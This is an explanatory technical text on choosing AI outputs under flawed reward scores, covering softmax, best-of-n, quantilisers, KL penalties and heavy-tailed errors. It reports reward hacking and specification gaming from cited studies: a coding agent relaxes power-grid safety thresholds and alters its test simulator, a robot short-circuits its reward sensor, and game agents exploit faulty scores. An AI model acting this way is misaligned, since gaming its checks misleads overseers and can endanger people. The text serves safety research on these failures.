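*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes a language model that can give three answers to a prompt. V is the probability that an answer is acceptable. U gives 60% of its weight to V and 40% to an irrelevant feature that the people who supplied the training comparisons happened to reward.

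| Answer | Baseline probability | V | Irrelevant feature | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Answer 3 is the worst and the rarest, but it has the highest score. Gans uses the example to compare the baseline with the limit of extreme optimisation. The softmax formula gives the values in between.

| λ | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Expected V | Covariance |
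|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.743 | 0.0097 |
| 10 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.824 | 0.0056 |
| 29 | 91.7% | 1.6% | 6.7% | 0.862 | 0.0000 |
| 100 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.784 | −0.0018 |
| 200 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.555 | −0.0021 |
| infinite | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.400 | 0 |

At λ = 0, expected V is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. Increasing λ at first mostly moves probability from answer 2 to answer 1, which correctly has the higher proxy score, by 0.14. Answer 3 scores only 0.02 above answer 1, so it gains on answer 1 much more slowly than answer 1 gains on answer 2. By λ = 29, answer 2 has almost disappeared, while the odds of answer 3 against answer 1 have grown by a factor of only 1.8. At this point, the benefit of further reducing answer 2 equals the harm from further promoting answer 3, so expected V peaks at about 0.862.

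Past that point, answer 2 has almost no probability left to lose, and the probability of answer 3 keeps growing. Expected V drops below the baseline's 0.743 when λ passes about 121. At λ = 200 the choice is effectively between answers 1 and 3, and expected V is 0.31 × 0.9 + 0.69 × 0.4, or about 0.555. Argmax always picks answer 3, which gives a V of 0.4.

The correlation between U and V under the baseline is 0.88. It is high because the baseline rarely produces answer 3, so it describes the effect of the first small increase in λ but gives very little information about argmax.

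Ordinary best-of-n follows the same pattern. Expected V peaks at about 0.844 with four candidates and is below the baseline from 19 candidates onwards, because best-of-n selects answer 3 whenever it is in the sample.

Softening works here largely because the baseline makes answer 3 rare. If all three answers start with equal probability, expected V at λ = 0 is 1.9/3, or 0.633. The pair that the proxy ranks correctly contributes 0.14 × 0.3 = 0.042 to the sum over pairs, before weighting. The two pairs that it ranks wrongly subtract 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 and 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032. These cancel exactly, so the covariance is zero. At any higher λ, it has the same sign as

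0.042 − 0.010 exp(0.16λ) − 0.032 exp(0.02λ),

which is negative whenever λ is above zero. The best λ is therefore 0, and the designer should ignore the score altogether, even though the answers, scores and true utilities are the same as before.

A designer who discovers what is wrong with answer 3 can do better than either version by removing it. Argmax then picks answer 1 and gets 0.9, compared with 0.862 for the best softmax, as the averaging argument implies.

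### When the runner-up is better

The top two scores determine whether a slightly soft choice beats argmax on a single menu. Let option 1 have the highest score and option 2 the next highest, with a gap of Δ between them and no ties. The odds of option 2 against option 1 are r exp(−λΔ), where r = b(2)/b(1) is their ratio in the baseline. The odds of every other option shrink faster as λ grows, so for large λ

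E[V] − V(1) ≈ r exp(−λΔ) × (V(2) − V(1)).

Only the last factor can be negative, so a slightly soft choice beats argmax if the runner-up is truly better than the top scorer and does worse if the runner-up is truly worse. In the three-answer example, the runner-up (answer 1) is truly better than the top scorer (answer 3) by 0.5. At λ = 400, r is 24.5 and exp(−λΔ) is exp(−8), so the formula gives a gain of 0.004 over argmax, which matches the exact calculation.

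This test applies only to slight softening. Suppose three options have equal baseline probabilities, scores of 3, 2 and 1, and true utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 1. The runner-up has lower true utility than the top scorer, so at λ = 5 softmax does slightly worse than argmax. But a completely random choice yields an expected true utility of 0.633, compared with argmax's 0.5, because the lowest-scoring option is the best one.

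The runner-up test is more useful when a developer must choose one value of λ for thousands of menus than when they have a single menu with known true utilities, where they can simply take the best option. Across many menus, each contributes in proportion to r exp(−λΔ), so those with the smallest gaps between the top two scores matter most. The developer can collect these menus, have experts judge the top two answers, and see whether the runner-up is better on average.

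### How often expected utility can change direction

The slope at one value of λ would be more informative if expected V could change direction only once. According to a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, expected V either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, for any bounded V. The theorem covers families of choice rules that have one adjustable setting and meet two conditions. First, raising the setting must always favour higher scores, meaning that the ratio of an option's new probability to its old one rises with its score. Second, the rate at which an option's log-probability grows with the setting must increase continuously with its score. Softmax meets both conditions, since that rate is U(i) − E[U], and so does best-of-n.

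This claim is too strong, as an example with four options shows. Suppose their scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, their baseline probabilities are 0.32, 0.48, 0.18 and 0.02, and their true utilities are 0, 1, 0 and 1. As λ increases from 0, expected V rises from 0.500 to 0.521 near λ = 0.49, falls back to 0.500 near λ = 1.39, and then climbs towards 1. A designer who stopped at the first peak would miss nearly all of the available gain.

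The proof relies on a result by Samuel Karlin. Under this result, the average of a fixed function over such a family cannot change sign more times as the setting rises than the function does as the score rises. But the proof applies the result to V multiplied by the growth rate of the log-probability, which changes with the setting and so is not a fixed function.

For softmax, a narrower version does hold if V has at most one peak or one dip as the score rises. Suppose V has a peak, and let c be any constant. V − c does not depend on λ and changes sign at most twice. If it changes sign twice, it goes from negative to positive and back to negative. By Karlin's result, if the average changes sign as many times as the function does, the signs also come in the same order. Expected V can therefore rise above c and then fall below it, but it cannot start above c, fall below it and rise above it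 again. Since this holds for every c, expected V has no dip and can turn at most once, at a peak. If V has a dip instead, the same argument applies with the signs reversed. Three options with different scores always meet the condition, because three values cannot have more than one peak or dip.

When expected V changes direction at most once as λ increases, the two tests together show which of four patterns a menu follows. The covariance at λ = 0 gives the initial direction, and the comparison of the top two options gives the final direction.

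| Pattern | Covariance at λ = 0 | Truly better of the top two | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Positive | Top scorer | Infinite |
| Reward hacking | Positive | Runner-up | In between |
| Reward grokking | Negative | Top scorer | Zero or infinite |
| Immediate decline | Negative | Runner-up | Zero |

The names come from the paper, which uses the slope of V at the lowest scores to determine the initial direction instead. That method is correct for a family that starts with nearly all its probability on the lowest-scoring options, but not for a softmax system, which starts at the baseline.

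The three-answer example shows reward hacking. With an even baseline, it shows immediate decline instead, because the covariance starts at zero and is negative from then on. Without answer 3, it shows monotonic improvement, with expected V rising from 0.75 to 0.9. Reward grokking requires different true utilities. If answers 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6, with the original baseline and scores, expected V falls from 0.649 to about 0.418 near λ = 38 and then climbs to 0.6. The baseline is still slightly better than argmax here. If answer 3 were worth 0.7, argmax would be better, but a designer who tried only small increases in λ would not discover this.

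### Errors with light tails

Designers rarely know the true utility of every option, but they may know something about how errors in the score arise. The score is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error.

Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. Each then accounts for half of any score on average, so E[V given U = u] = u/2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, and U has a standard deviation of √2, so the top score among 100 candidates averages about 3.55. The winner's expected V is half of that, about 1.77. The score therefore overstates the winner's V by about 1.77 on average, which is the optimiser's curse, but the winner is still the best choice because the runner-up's expected V is only about 1.52. Every candidate's expected V is half its score, so softening the choice lowers expected V by moving probability to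 lower-scoring candidates.

This result extends beyond the normal distribution. Softmax multiplies each option's baseline probability by exp(λU), which equals exp(λV) × exp(λX). If V and X are independent under the baseline, they remain independent at every λ for which softmax exists. The covariance of U and V then equals the variance of V, which is never negative. In the normal case, this variance is 1 at every λ, so expected V equals λ under softmax over the whole baseline population.

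Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider a language model trained to earn a high score while paying a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, as in the derivation of softmax. If V and the error are independent and both have light tails, and V has no upper limit, expected V grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. (For softmax to exist at every λ, the tails must fall faster than any exponential, as normal tails do.)

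Independence is a demanding assumption. In the three-answer example, a high λ is harmful because the irrelevant feature is strongest in the worst answer. It is not enough for the errors to average zero at every level of V. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where V is standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with large errors, so requiring an even higher score cannot push expected V above 1.

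### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows, so very large values are rare but not extremely rare. The distribution of financial returns is a familiar example.

With errors like these, the highest scores consist mostly of error, even if the error is independent of V. If V and the error X are both standard normal, the most likely explanation for a score of 10 is an even split, with V and X both equal to 5. This split is e^25, or about 72 billion, times more likely than V = 0 and X = 10. If V stays normal but X follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks similar near the centre but has heavy tails, the even split becomes about 20,000 times less likely than V = 0 and X = 10. Expected V is then about 0.4 at a score of 10, compared with 5 under normal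 errors, and only about 0.2 at a score of 20.

Expected V is therefore lower for an option with an extremely high score than for one with a moderately high score. Kwa and colleagues prove this for a system that accepts only options scoring above some threshold. If the error is independent of V and has a suitably regular heavy tail, and V's own tail is sufficiently lighter, then expected V returns to its average before any selection as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In this model, the selection loses its benefit but does not push expected V below that average.

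Softmax gives weak protection against a candidate with a huge error. If one candidate out of 100 scores 10 points more than the others and λ is 1, softmax is about 22,000 times as likely to pick it as any particular one of the others. Setting λ low enough to prevent this would also ignore most of the useful differences among the ordinary candidates. A rule that used only the ranking, or that capped very high scores, would not give the outlier such a large advantage for the size of its score.

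### Why a KL penalty does not fix heavy tails

Developers commonly use a KL penalty to keep a trained model close to the original, hoping that the score remains reliable there. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely when the score has a heavy tail under the original model. For any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some distribution achieves that average while staying within the limit.

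To construct one, choose a high threshold t and increase the probability of scores above t until it equals c/t, for some constant c. Leave everything else in proportion. Scores above t are worth at least t each, so together they add at least c to the average. If T(t) is the original probability of exceeding t, the KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × log(1/T(t)).

If the tail is exponential, log(1/T(t)) grows in proportion to t and the penalty never disappears. If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so raising the threshold reduces the penalty for the same increase in the average score. The next table compares a heavy tail, T(t) = 1/t³, with an exponential one, T(t) = e^(−t), when c = 10.

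| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t afterwards | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed model behaves like the original 99.999% of the time. Very occasionally it produces an output with an enormous score, which raises its average score by about 15 but hardly changes true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has a light tail, its average must approach the original model's average as the KL divergence approaches zero. The average score can therefore grow without limit while expected V does not increase.

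The construction also works for language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The score depends only on the finished text, so one can first choose a distribution over finished texts and then work out the token probabilities that produce it.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them. With a penalty proportional to KL divergence, they think it more likely that the score and the divergence will both grow, in which case V may grow too. They are more worried about systems with a fixed KL limit, where a model that already cheats occasionally can raise its score by cheating more severely each time and stay within the limit by letting the quality of its ordinary answers decline.

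Capping the score removes its heavy tail, but it creates a new error if V itself is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward left them out.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, then used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavy tail, but its scores on the chat model's texts, which are closer to real use, showed no sign of one.

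Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found would do little to help a model exploit the reward model. A chat model that produced it 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and both reward models are small by current standards, so these results do not show that larger reward models have light tails.

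Light tails are reassuring only if the error is also independent of V, and other evidence suggests that it isn't. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found that true performance declines when a model optimises a learned reward too hard, which should not happen with light-tailed, independent errors. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on V, because optimising the score brings out features that the reward model scores highly and people dislike. They also mention that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavy tails. Either explanation would give a designer a reason to limit λ, but checking the tail of the score would not reveal dependence.

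### Weak proxies and limited capability

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that when a very capable agent's proxy contains limited information about what its designer wants, the agent can do much worse than one that acts at random.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible policies. 900 of them lead to the same ordinary outcome, worth 1, and the other 100 each lead to a different strange outcome, worth 0. A policy chosen at random has an expected value of 0.9. Now suppose the agent instead maximises a score that gives each outcome a random number unrelated to its worth. Each of the 101 outcomes is equally likely to have the highest score, so the expected value falls to about 0.01. Random choice was safe because most policies lead to the ordinary outcome, but a capable optimiser no longer benefits from this.

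Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its proxy is based on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent relaxes the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes, and an agent with little skill could not make either change.

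They prove that a proxy must contain a minimum amount of information before a fully capable agent can maximise it safely. This minimum is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the proxy must identify before one of them is likely to be achievable. They suggest this could be millions or billions of terabytes for the coding agent.

That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share a value and argue that the requirement would still be very large, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

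Their result about limited capability does not need this assumption. They model a limited agent as choosing policies by softmax, starting from an even distribution over the best policies available to someone who knows neither the environment nor the designer's preferences. They prove that, however small the permitted amount of information, some proxy within that limit combined with some λ above zero beats the best uninformed policy. The only substantial condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out to be better than others. They call the result Goldilocks' Law because the agent needs the right amount of capability.

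The proof applies the covariance test at λ = 0 to a proxy equal to ηV plus independent normal noise, where η is a small positive number. A small enough η keeps the information in the proxy within the limit. The noise adds nothing to the covariance on average, so the average covariance is η times the average variance of V among the starting policies. This is positive for any η above zero, so a small increase in λ raises expected V.

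The proof relies on choosing the proxy, but a designer usually has to work with an existing one. If that proxy has a negative covariance with V under the baseline, as in the reward grokking example, a small increase in λ does harm. Even when the covariance is positive, the theorem does not give a value for λ, and the gain from a very weak proxy may be too small to notice.

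## Choosing a random rule and a baseline

The covariance and runner-up tests both require some information about true utility. A designer who has none can still choose a rule that limits the harm an unknown error in the score can do. Quantilisers and softmax each guarantee such a limit, but for different errors. Both limits are only relative to the system's baseline, so neither helps much if the baseline is bad.

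### How a quantiliser chooses

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser in a 2016 paper. It samples from the top fraction q of the baseline, ranked by U. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, calls the quantiliser a compromise between a person and a maximiser, provided the baseline describes what people do.

1. Rank the options from the highest U to the lowest.
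2. Go down the list, adding up baseline probabilities, until the total reaches q. If an option would take the total past q, count only the part that is needed.
3. Divide the counted probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1, and draw one option.

A quantiliser with q = 1 reproduces the baseline, and with a small enough q it becomes argmax. When there are too many options to list, a system can approximate a 0.1-quantiliser by drawing 1,000 candidates from the baseline, keeping the 100 highest-scoring ones, and picking one of those with equal probability.

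In the example with three answers, the ranking is answer 3, answer 1, answer 2.

| q | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.743 |
| 0.75 | 65.3% | 32.0% | 2.7% | 0.791 |
| 0.51 | 96.1% | 0% | 3.9% | 0.880 |
| 0.10 | 80.0% | 0% | 20.0% | 0.800 |
| 0.04 | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0.650 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.400 |

At q = 0.51, the top fraction contains all of answer 3 (2%) and answer 1 (49%). Expected V is then about 0.880, compared with 0.862 for the best softmax. Softmax can remove answer 2 only by raising λ, which also raises the odds of answer 3 against answer 1. The quantiliser drops answer 2 entirely and keeps those odds at their baseline value. However, choosing q = 0.51 requires knowing V, and the quantiliser does worse than the baseline when q is below about 0.064.

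### A limit on expected cost

Let c(i) be any cost of option i that is never negative. It might be the number of people hurt, or the amount by which U overstates V. The designer does not need to know what it is. Because the procedure only ever divides baseline probabilities by q or discards them, the quantiliser's probability Q(i) for any option is at most b(i)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(i) and adding up over the options gives

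Σ Q(i) c(i) ≤ (1/q) Σ b(i) c(i).

The expected harm from a 0.1-quantiliser is therefore at most 10 times the baseline's, and from a 0.01-quantiliser at most 100 times. The actual harm may be much lower. In the example, the baseline gives an unacceptable answer 25.7% of the time, so a quantiliser with q = 0.51 does so at most about 50% of the time, but the actual rate is 12%.

The bound also answers an objection to satisficing, an older idea in which a system accepts any option that is good enough. The objection is that building a maximiser and handing the task over to it may well be good enough. MIRI points out that this need not be a good way to quantilise. If the baseline hands over control once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantiliser does so at most once in 100,000.

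Taylor also proved that no other rule has a higher expected U than the quantiliser while keeping the same limit for every possible cost. If a rule gives some option a probability above b(i)/q, a cost that falls on that option alone would break the limit. Every rule that keeps the limit must therefore hold each option at or below b(i)/q. The highest average score under these caps comes from filling them from the top of the ranking, which is what the quantiliser does.

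This can be turned into a guarantee about true utility. If U overstates V by at most k on average under the baseline, counting underestimates as zero, then

expected V ≥ (average U under the quantiliser) − k/q.

Suppose the baseline's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest when q is the square root of 2k. With k = 0.005, the best q is 0.1 and the guarantee is 0.90, compared with 0.495 for copying the baseline. Once k reaches 0.5, the best q is 1, which means copying the baseline.

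Cutting off the very top of the ranking too does not improve the guarantee, even though extreme scores are the most suspicious. The guarantee must hold whichever options are overestimated, and this cut only lowers the average score. In the example, the cut would remove answer 3 and give the full 0.9. To justify it in general, a designer needs some further reason to think that errors concentrate at the top, such as the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier.

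### Early tests

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) published the first formal study of quantilising in systems that learn from rewards, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They consider an agent that moves between states and observes a reward in each. In a few corrupt states, the observed reward is wrong. In one example, a cleaning robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

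Without further assumptions, no agent can guarantee good performance. For every world in which the shower's reward is a fault and baking cakes is valuable, there is another with the same observations in which the shower is valuable and the reward for baking cakes is a fault. Everitt and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

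They then assume that only a fraction f of the states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. (For any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ.) Their quantilising agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays in it. At least a fraction 1 − δ of all states pass this threshold, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most f/(1 − δ). The agent's average true reward is therefore at least

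δ × [1 − f/(1 − δ)].

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which guarantees a true reward of at least (1 − √f)². If one state in 1,000 is corrupt (f = 0.001), the agent loses at most about 0.06 of a maximum reward of 1. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose nearly all of the true reward.

Randomising helps when corruption coincides with the states the agent would otherwise choose, just as shuffling a list protects a sorting program from inputs that would make it slow. Everitt and colleagues note that randomising would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were scattered at random.

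They tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the rest had 0.1. They compared Q-learning, a standard method that here took its best-rated action about 90% of the time, with softmax at one temperature and with quantilising agents at three thresholds. The table shows average true reward over 100 runs. Its last column gives what an agent would earn by choosing with equal probability among the corrupt tile and the goals.

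| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilising agents | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

Quantilising did much better than the alternatives when there were several goals. With one goal, it did worse than an even choice, and at the two higher thresholds the agents mostly ended up on the corrupt tile. Results also varied a lot between runs, because an agent that picks one tile and stays there earns either 0.9 or nothing. The comparison with softmax is limited, because softmax might have done better at other temperatures.

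In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) used recordings of human play in three computer games as the baseline. For each game, Carey ranked the recordings by a faulty score and trained a neural network to imitate those in the top fraction q.

- In Mountain Car, the player should drive out of a valley quickly, but the faulty score rewarded being far to the right. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finishing line.
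- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel forwards without falling, but the faulty score rewarded leaning forwards. The maximiser leaned and fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the faulty score was the game's own. The true score subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the maximiser did indefinitely.

The quantilisers beat the maximiser in all three games. Plain imitation of all the recordings did too, and it is the more demanding comparison. Quantilising clearly improved on imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. It did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. One difficulty is that the guarantee applies to the exact top fraction, not to a network's imitation of it. Carey had 380 recordings of pinball, so the top 1% gives the network about four games to imitate.

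These experiments are small and old. LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, still describes the quantiliser in *Quantilization* as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Softmax as insurance against an adversary

The guarantee for softmax comes from the KL penalty in the problem it solves. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) proved in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* that penalised problems of this kind are equivalent to a contest with an imaginary adversary, who changes the rewards to minimise the best achievable result but is penalised for moving them away from the originals. The solution to the original penalised problem is also an optimal policy for the changed rewards.

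Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, express the price as a limit on what the adversary can do. Suppose the adversary subtracts Δ(i) from the score of option i, where a negative Δ(i) raises the score. With a KL penalty, the changes must satisfy

Σ b(i) exp(λΔ(i)) ≤ 1.

An adversary who changes no scores meets this limit exactly, so an adversary who lowers some scores must raise others. A smaller λ allows larger changes.

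The limit determines how much harm the adversary can do to a rule P. Because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average,

λ Σ P(i)Δ(i) − KL(P, b) = Σ P(i) log[b(i) exp(λΔ(i)) / P(i)] ≤ log Σ b(i) exp(λΔ(i)) ≤ 0.

The adversary can therefore lower the rule's expected score by at most KL(P, b)/λ. It achieves this maximum with the change

Δ(i) = (1/λ) log(P(i)/b(i)),

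which lowers the scores of options that the rule chooses more often than the baseline does and raises the others. (Brekelmans and colleagues write π and π₀ for P and b, and β for λ.) A designer who wants the best worst case against this adversary should thus maximise average U minus KL(P, b)/λ, and the solution is softmax.

For softmax, log(P(i)/b(i)) equals λU(i) − log Z, where Z is the denominator of the softmax formula. The worst change is then U(i) − (1/λ) log Z. The attack subtracts this from U(i), which leaves every option with the same score, (1/λ) log Z. In the three-answer example with λ = 29, the attack looks like this.

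| Answer | Score U | Adversary's change | Score after the attack | True utility V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.022 | 0.598 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.48 | +0.118 | 0.598 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.64 | −0.042 | 0.598 | 0.4 |

When all options are tied, every rule is optimal, so being optimal for the altered scores doesn't distinguish softmax. Softmax differs from other rules in how well it does when the adversary can respond to it. As in the game against Nature, the adversary knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If the system always gave answer 3, the adversary could lower its expected score to 0.505, and if it always gave answer 1, to 0.595. Softmax guarantees an expected score of 0.598.

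The softmax's guarantee is only 0.003 higher than the guarantee for always choosing answer 1, and its true value is lower, at 0.862 compared with 0.9. The guarantee does not reflect this difference because the real errors are nothing like the adversary's. The score understates answer 1 by 0.28 and answer 2 by 0.12, and overstates answer 3 by 0.24. Errors of this size exceed the adversary's limit for any λ above about 16, so the basic guarantee does not cover them at λ = 29.

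Brekelmans and colleagues give a similar example in a grid world where an agent earns 5 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the worst-case adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. A policy that hedges against these changes protects well against the possibility that water is valuable, but less well against the possibility that the goal is harmful and everything else is scored correctly.

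A more general version of the inequality covers any error. Writing X(i) for U(i) − V(i),

expected V under softmax ≥ (1/λ) log Z − (1/λ) log Σ b(i) exp(λX(i)).

The last term is small if large overestimates are extremely rare under the baseline, and it grows quickly if they are not. With a heavy-tailed error and an unlimited range of options, the term is infinite, so there is no guarantee. The quantiliser's guarantee requires only that the average overestimate be finite, which is true for many heavy-tailed errors. For the errors in the three-answer example, softmax with λ = 29 guarantees an expected V of 0.49, and the quantiliser with q = 0.51 guarantees 0.61.

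### Comparing the two rules

The rules differ mainly in how they treat a rare option with a very large error. Suppose 0.1% of the baseline consists of flawed options whose scores are too high, and the other options all have the same score. The next table gives the probability of choosing a flawed option.

| Flawed options score higher by | Softmax, λ = 1 | Quantiliser, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1% |
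| 5 | 13% | 1% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 1% |

Softmax is slightly safer when the error is small, but the quantiliser's risk does not depend on the size of the error. The same cap applies to good options, so if those options really were better by 100, the quantiliser would still choose them only 1% of the time. The quantiliser suits tasks where doing somewhat better than the baseline is enough, but not a search for a single outstanding result.

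The quantiliser also uses less information than softmax. It needs only the ranking, so a designer can double the scores, square them (if they are positive) or replace them with percentiles without changing any choice. Softmax also uses the gaps between scores, which helps when the gaps are informative. If two options score 0.90 and 0.89 and a third scores 0.10, softmax treats the top two almost alike, but a quantiliser whose cut-off falls between them keeps the first and drops the second.

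Both rules take more computation as they become more selective. One exact method is to draw an option from the baseline, keep it with a probability proportional to P(i)/b(i), and otherwise try again. The average number of draws equals the largest value of P(i)/b(i). For a quantiliser, that is at most 1/q, or about 2 draws in the example at q = 0.51. For softmax at λ = 29, it is 3.3 draws, and it approaches 50 as λ grows because answer 3 has a baseline probability of 1 in 50. The quantiliser requires the cut-off score, which the designer can estimate from a batch of draws. Softmax requires the highest possible score, unless the designer accepts the approximation in soft best-of-n.

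Developers can avoid repeated draws by training the model to produce the softmax distribution directly. Gans points out that this training fixes one score in the model, which takes less computation at the time of use but makes the model harder to adapt when the objective changes or turns out to be wrong. A developer who leaves the baseline model unchanged and selects afterwards can replace U or change q the same day.

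### Rare disasters and long plans

A factor of 1/q is reassuring only if the baseline's expected harm is low. If people doing a task cause a disaster once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantiliser may cause one every 10,000 attempts. That rate is within the bound, and it will occur if the disasters all come from actions that score well, such as skipping a slow safety check. A system that makes a million decisions a day would then cause about 100 disasters a day.

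The problem is worse for plans with many steps. If a system quantilises each step separately, the caps multiply, so ten steps with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence 10 billion times as likely as it is under the baseline. Suppose a system names two numbers between 0 and 1, gains their sum, and causes harm only if both exceed 0.875. Under a uniform baseline, the harm occurs once in 64 attempts on average. A system that quantilises each number separately with q = 1/8 always picks both from the top eighth, so it always causes the harm. If it quantilises the pair as a whole with the same q, the harm occurs one time in eight.

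Quantilising whole plans therefore restores the bound, but it leaves little room to improve on the baseline. If q is 0.1 for a plan of 100 steps and the system spreads its selection evenly over the steps, each chosen step can be only about 2% more likely than under the baseline.

A less restrictive approach assumes that the total cost is the sum of what each step costs on its own. The cost of quantilising every step separately is then still at most 1/q times the baseline's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends the idea to agents whose actions affect which situations they meet later, replacing the unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward at each step. The best policy in this setting need only depend on the current situation and can be found in polynomial time, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

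The assumption fails when harmless acts combine into a harmful one. For example, a trading system might buy or sell one share every minute. In the baseline, each choice is a coin toss, and no single trade does any damage. But another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. Quantilising with q = 1/2 at each step lets the system choose every trade, and so write any program of that length. A bound that adds up the harm from individual trades would put the danger at no more than twice the baseline's. But the baseline would produce that particular program with a probability of only 1 in 2 to the power of a million, while the system can produce it with certainty.

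Sampling from whole policies can also fail when an agent can enter and leave a single corrupt state in many ways, as Everitt and colleagues describe. Most of the high-scoring policies may then get their reward from that state, so choosing among them at random gives no protection. They propose sampling only from policies that get their rewards from different states. They define an agent that samples this way for theoretical purposes and say it needs too much data, memory and computation for practical use.

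### Unbounded benefits and harms

The quantiliser's bound assumes that costs are never negative. Real actions can also have benefits that the score omits, and these can cancel out large harms in the baseline's average. Suppose people take two actions equally often. Unknown to the designer, one does 1,000 units of good and the other 1,000 units of harm, so the average effect is zero. If U ranks the harmful action slightly higher, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 always takes it and does 1,000 units of harm every time.

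Carey writes true utility as the score plus a hidden term, which averages at least −k under the baseline. He then works out which rule has the best guarantee in each case.

| What the designer knows about the hidden term | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| It has an upper limit but no lower limit | Quantiliser |
| It has a lower limit but no upper limit | Argmax or copying the baseline |
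| It has neither | Copying the baseline |

If the hidden term is never more than some positive number M, the quantiliser's guarantee becomes

expected V ≥ (average U under the quantiliser) − k/q − M(1 − q)/q.

In the two-action example, k is 0, M is 1,000 and q is 0.5, so the last term is 1,000, which equals the actual loss. If M is unknown or unlimited, the formula gives no guarantee.

In the middle case, no option can have a hidden loss greater than some known amount. The baseline's acceptable average may then depend on one rare option with an enormous hidden benefit. A quantiliser that leaves this option out may incur the maximum loss on everything else. Argmax risks the same loss and has a higher score, so the designer should either maximise or not select at all.

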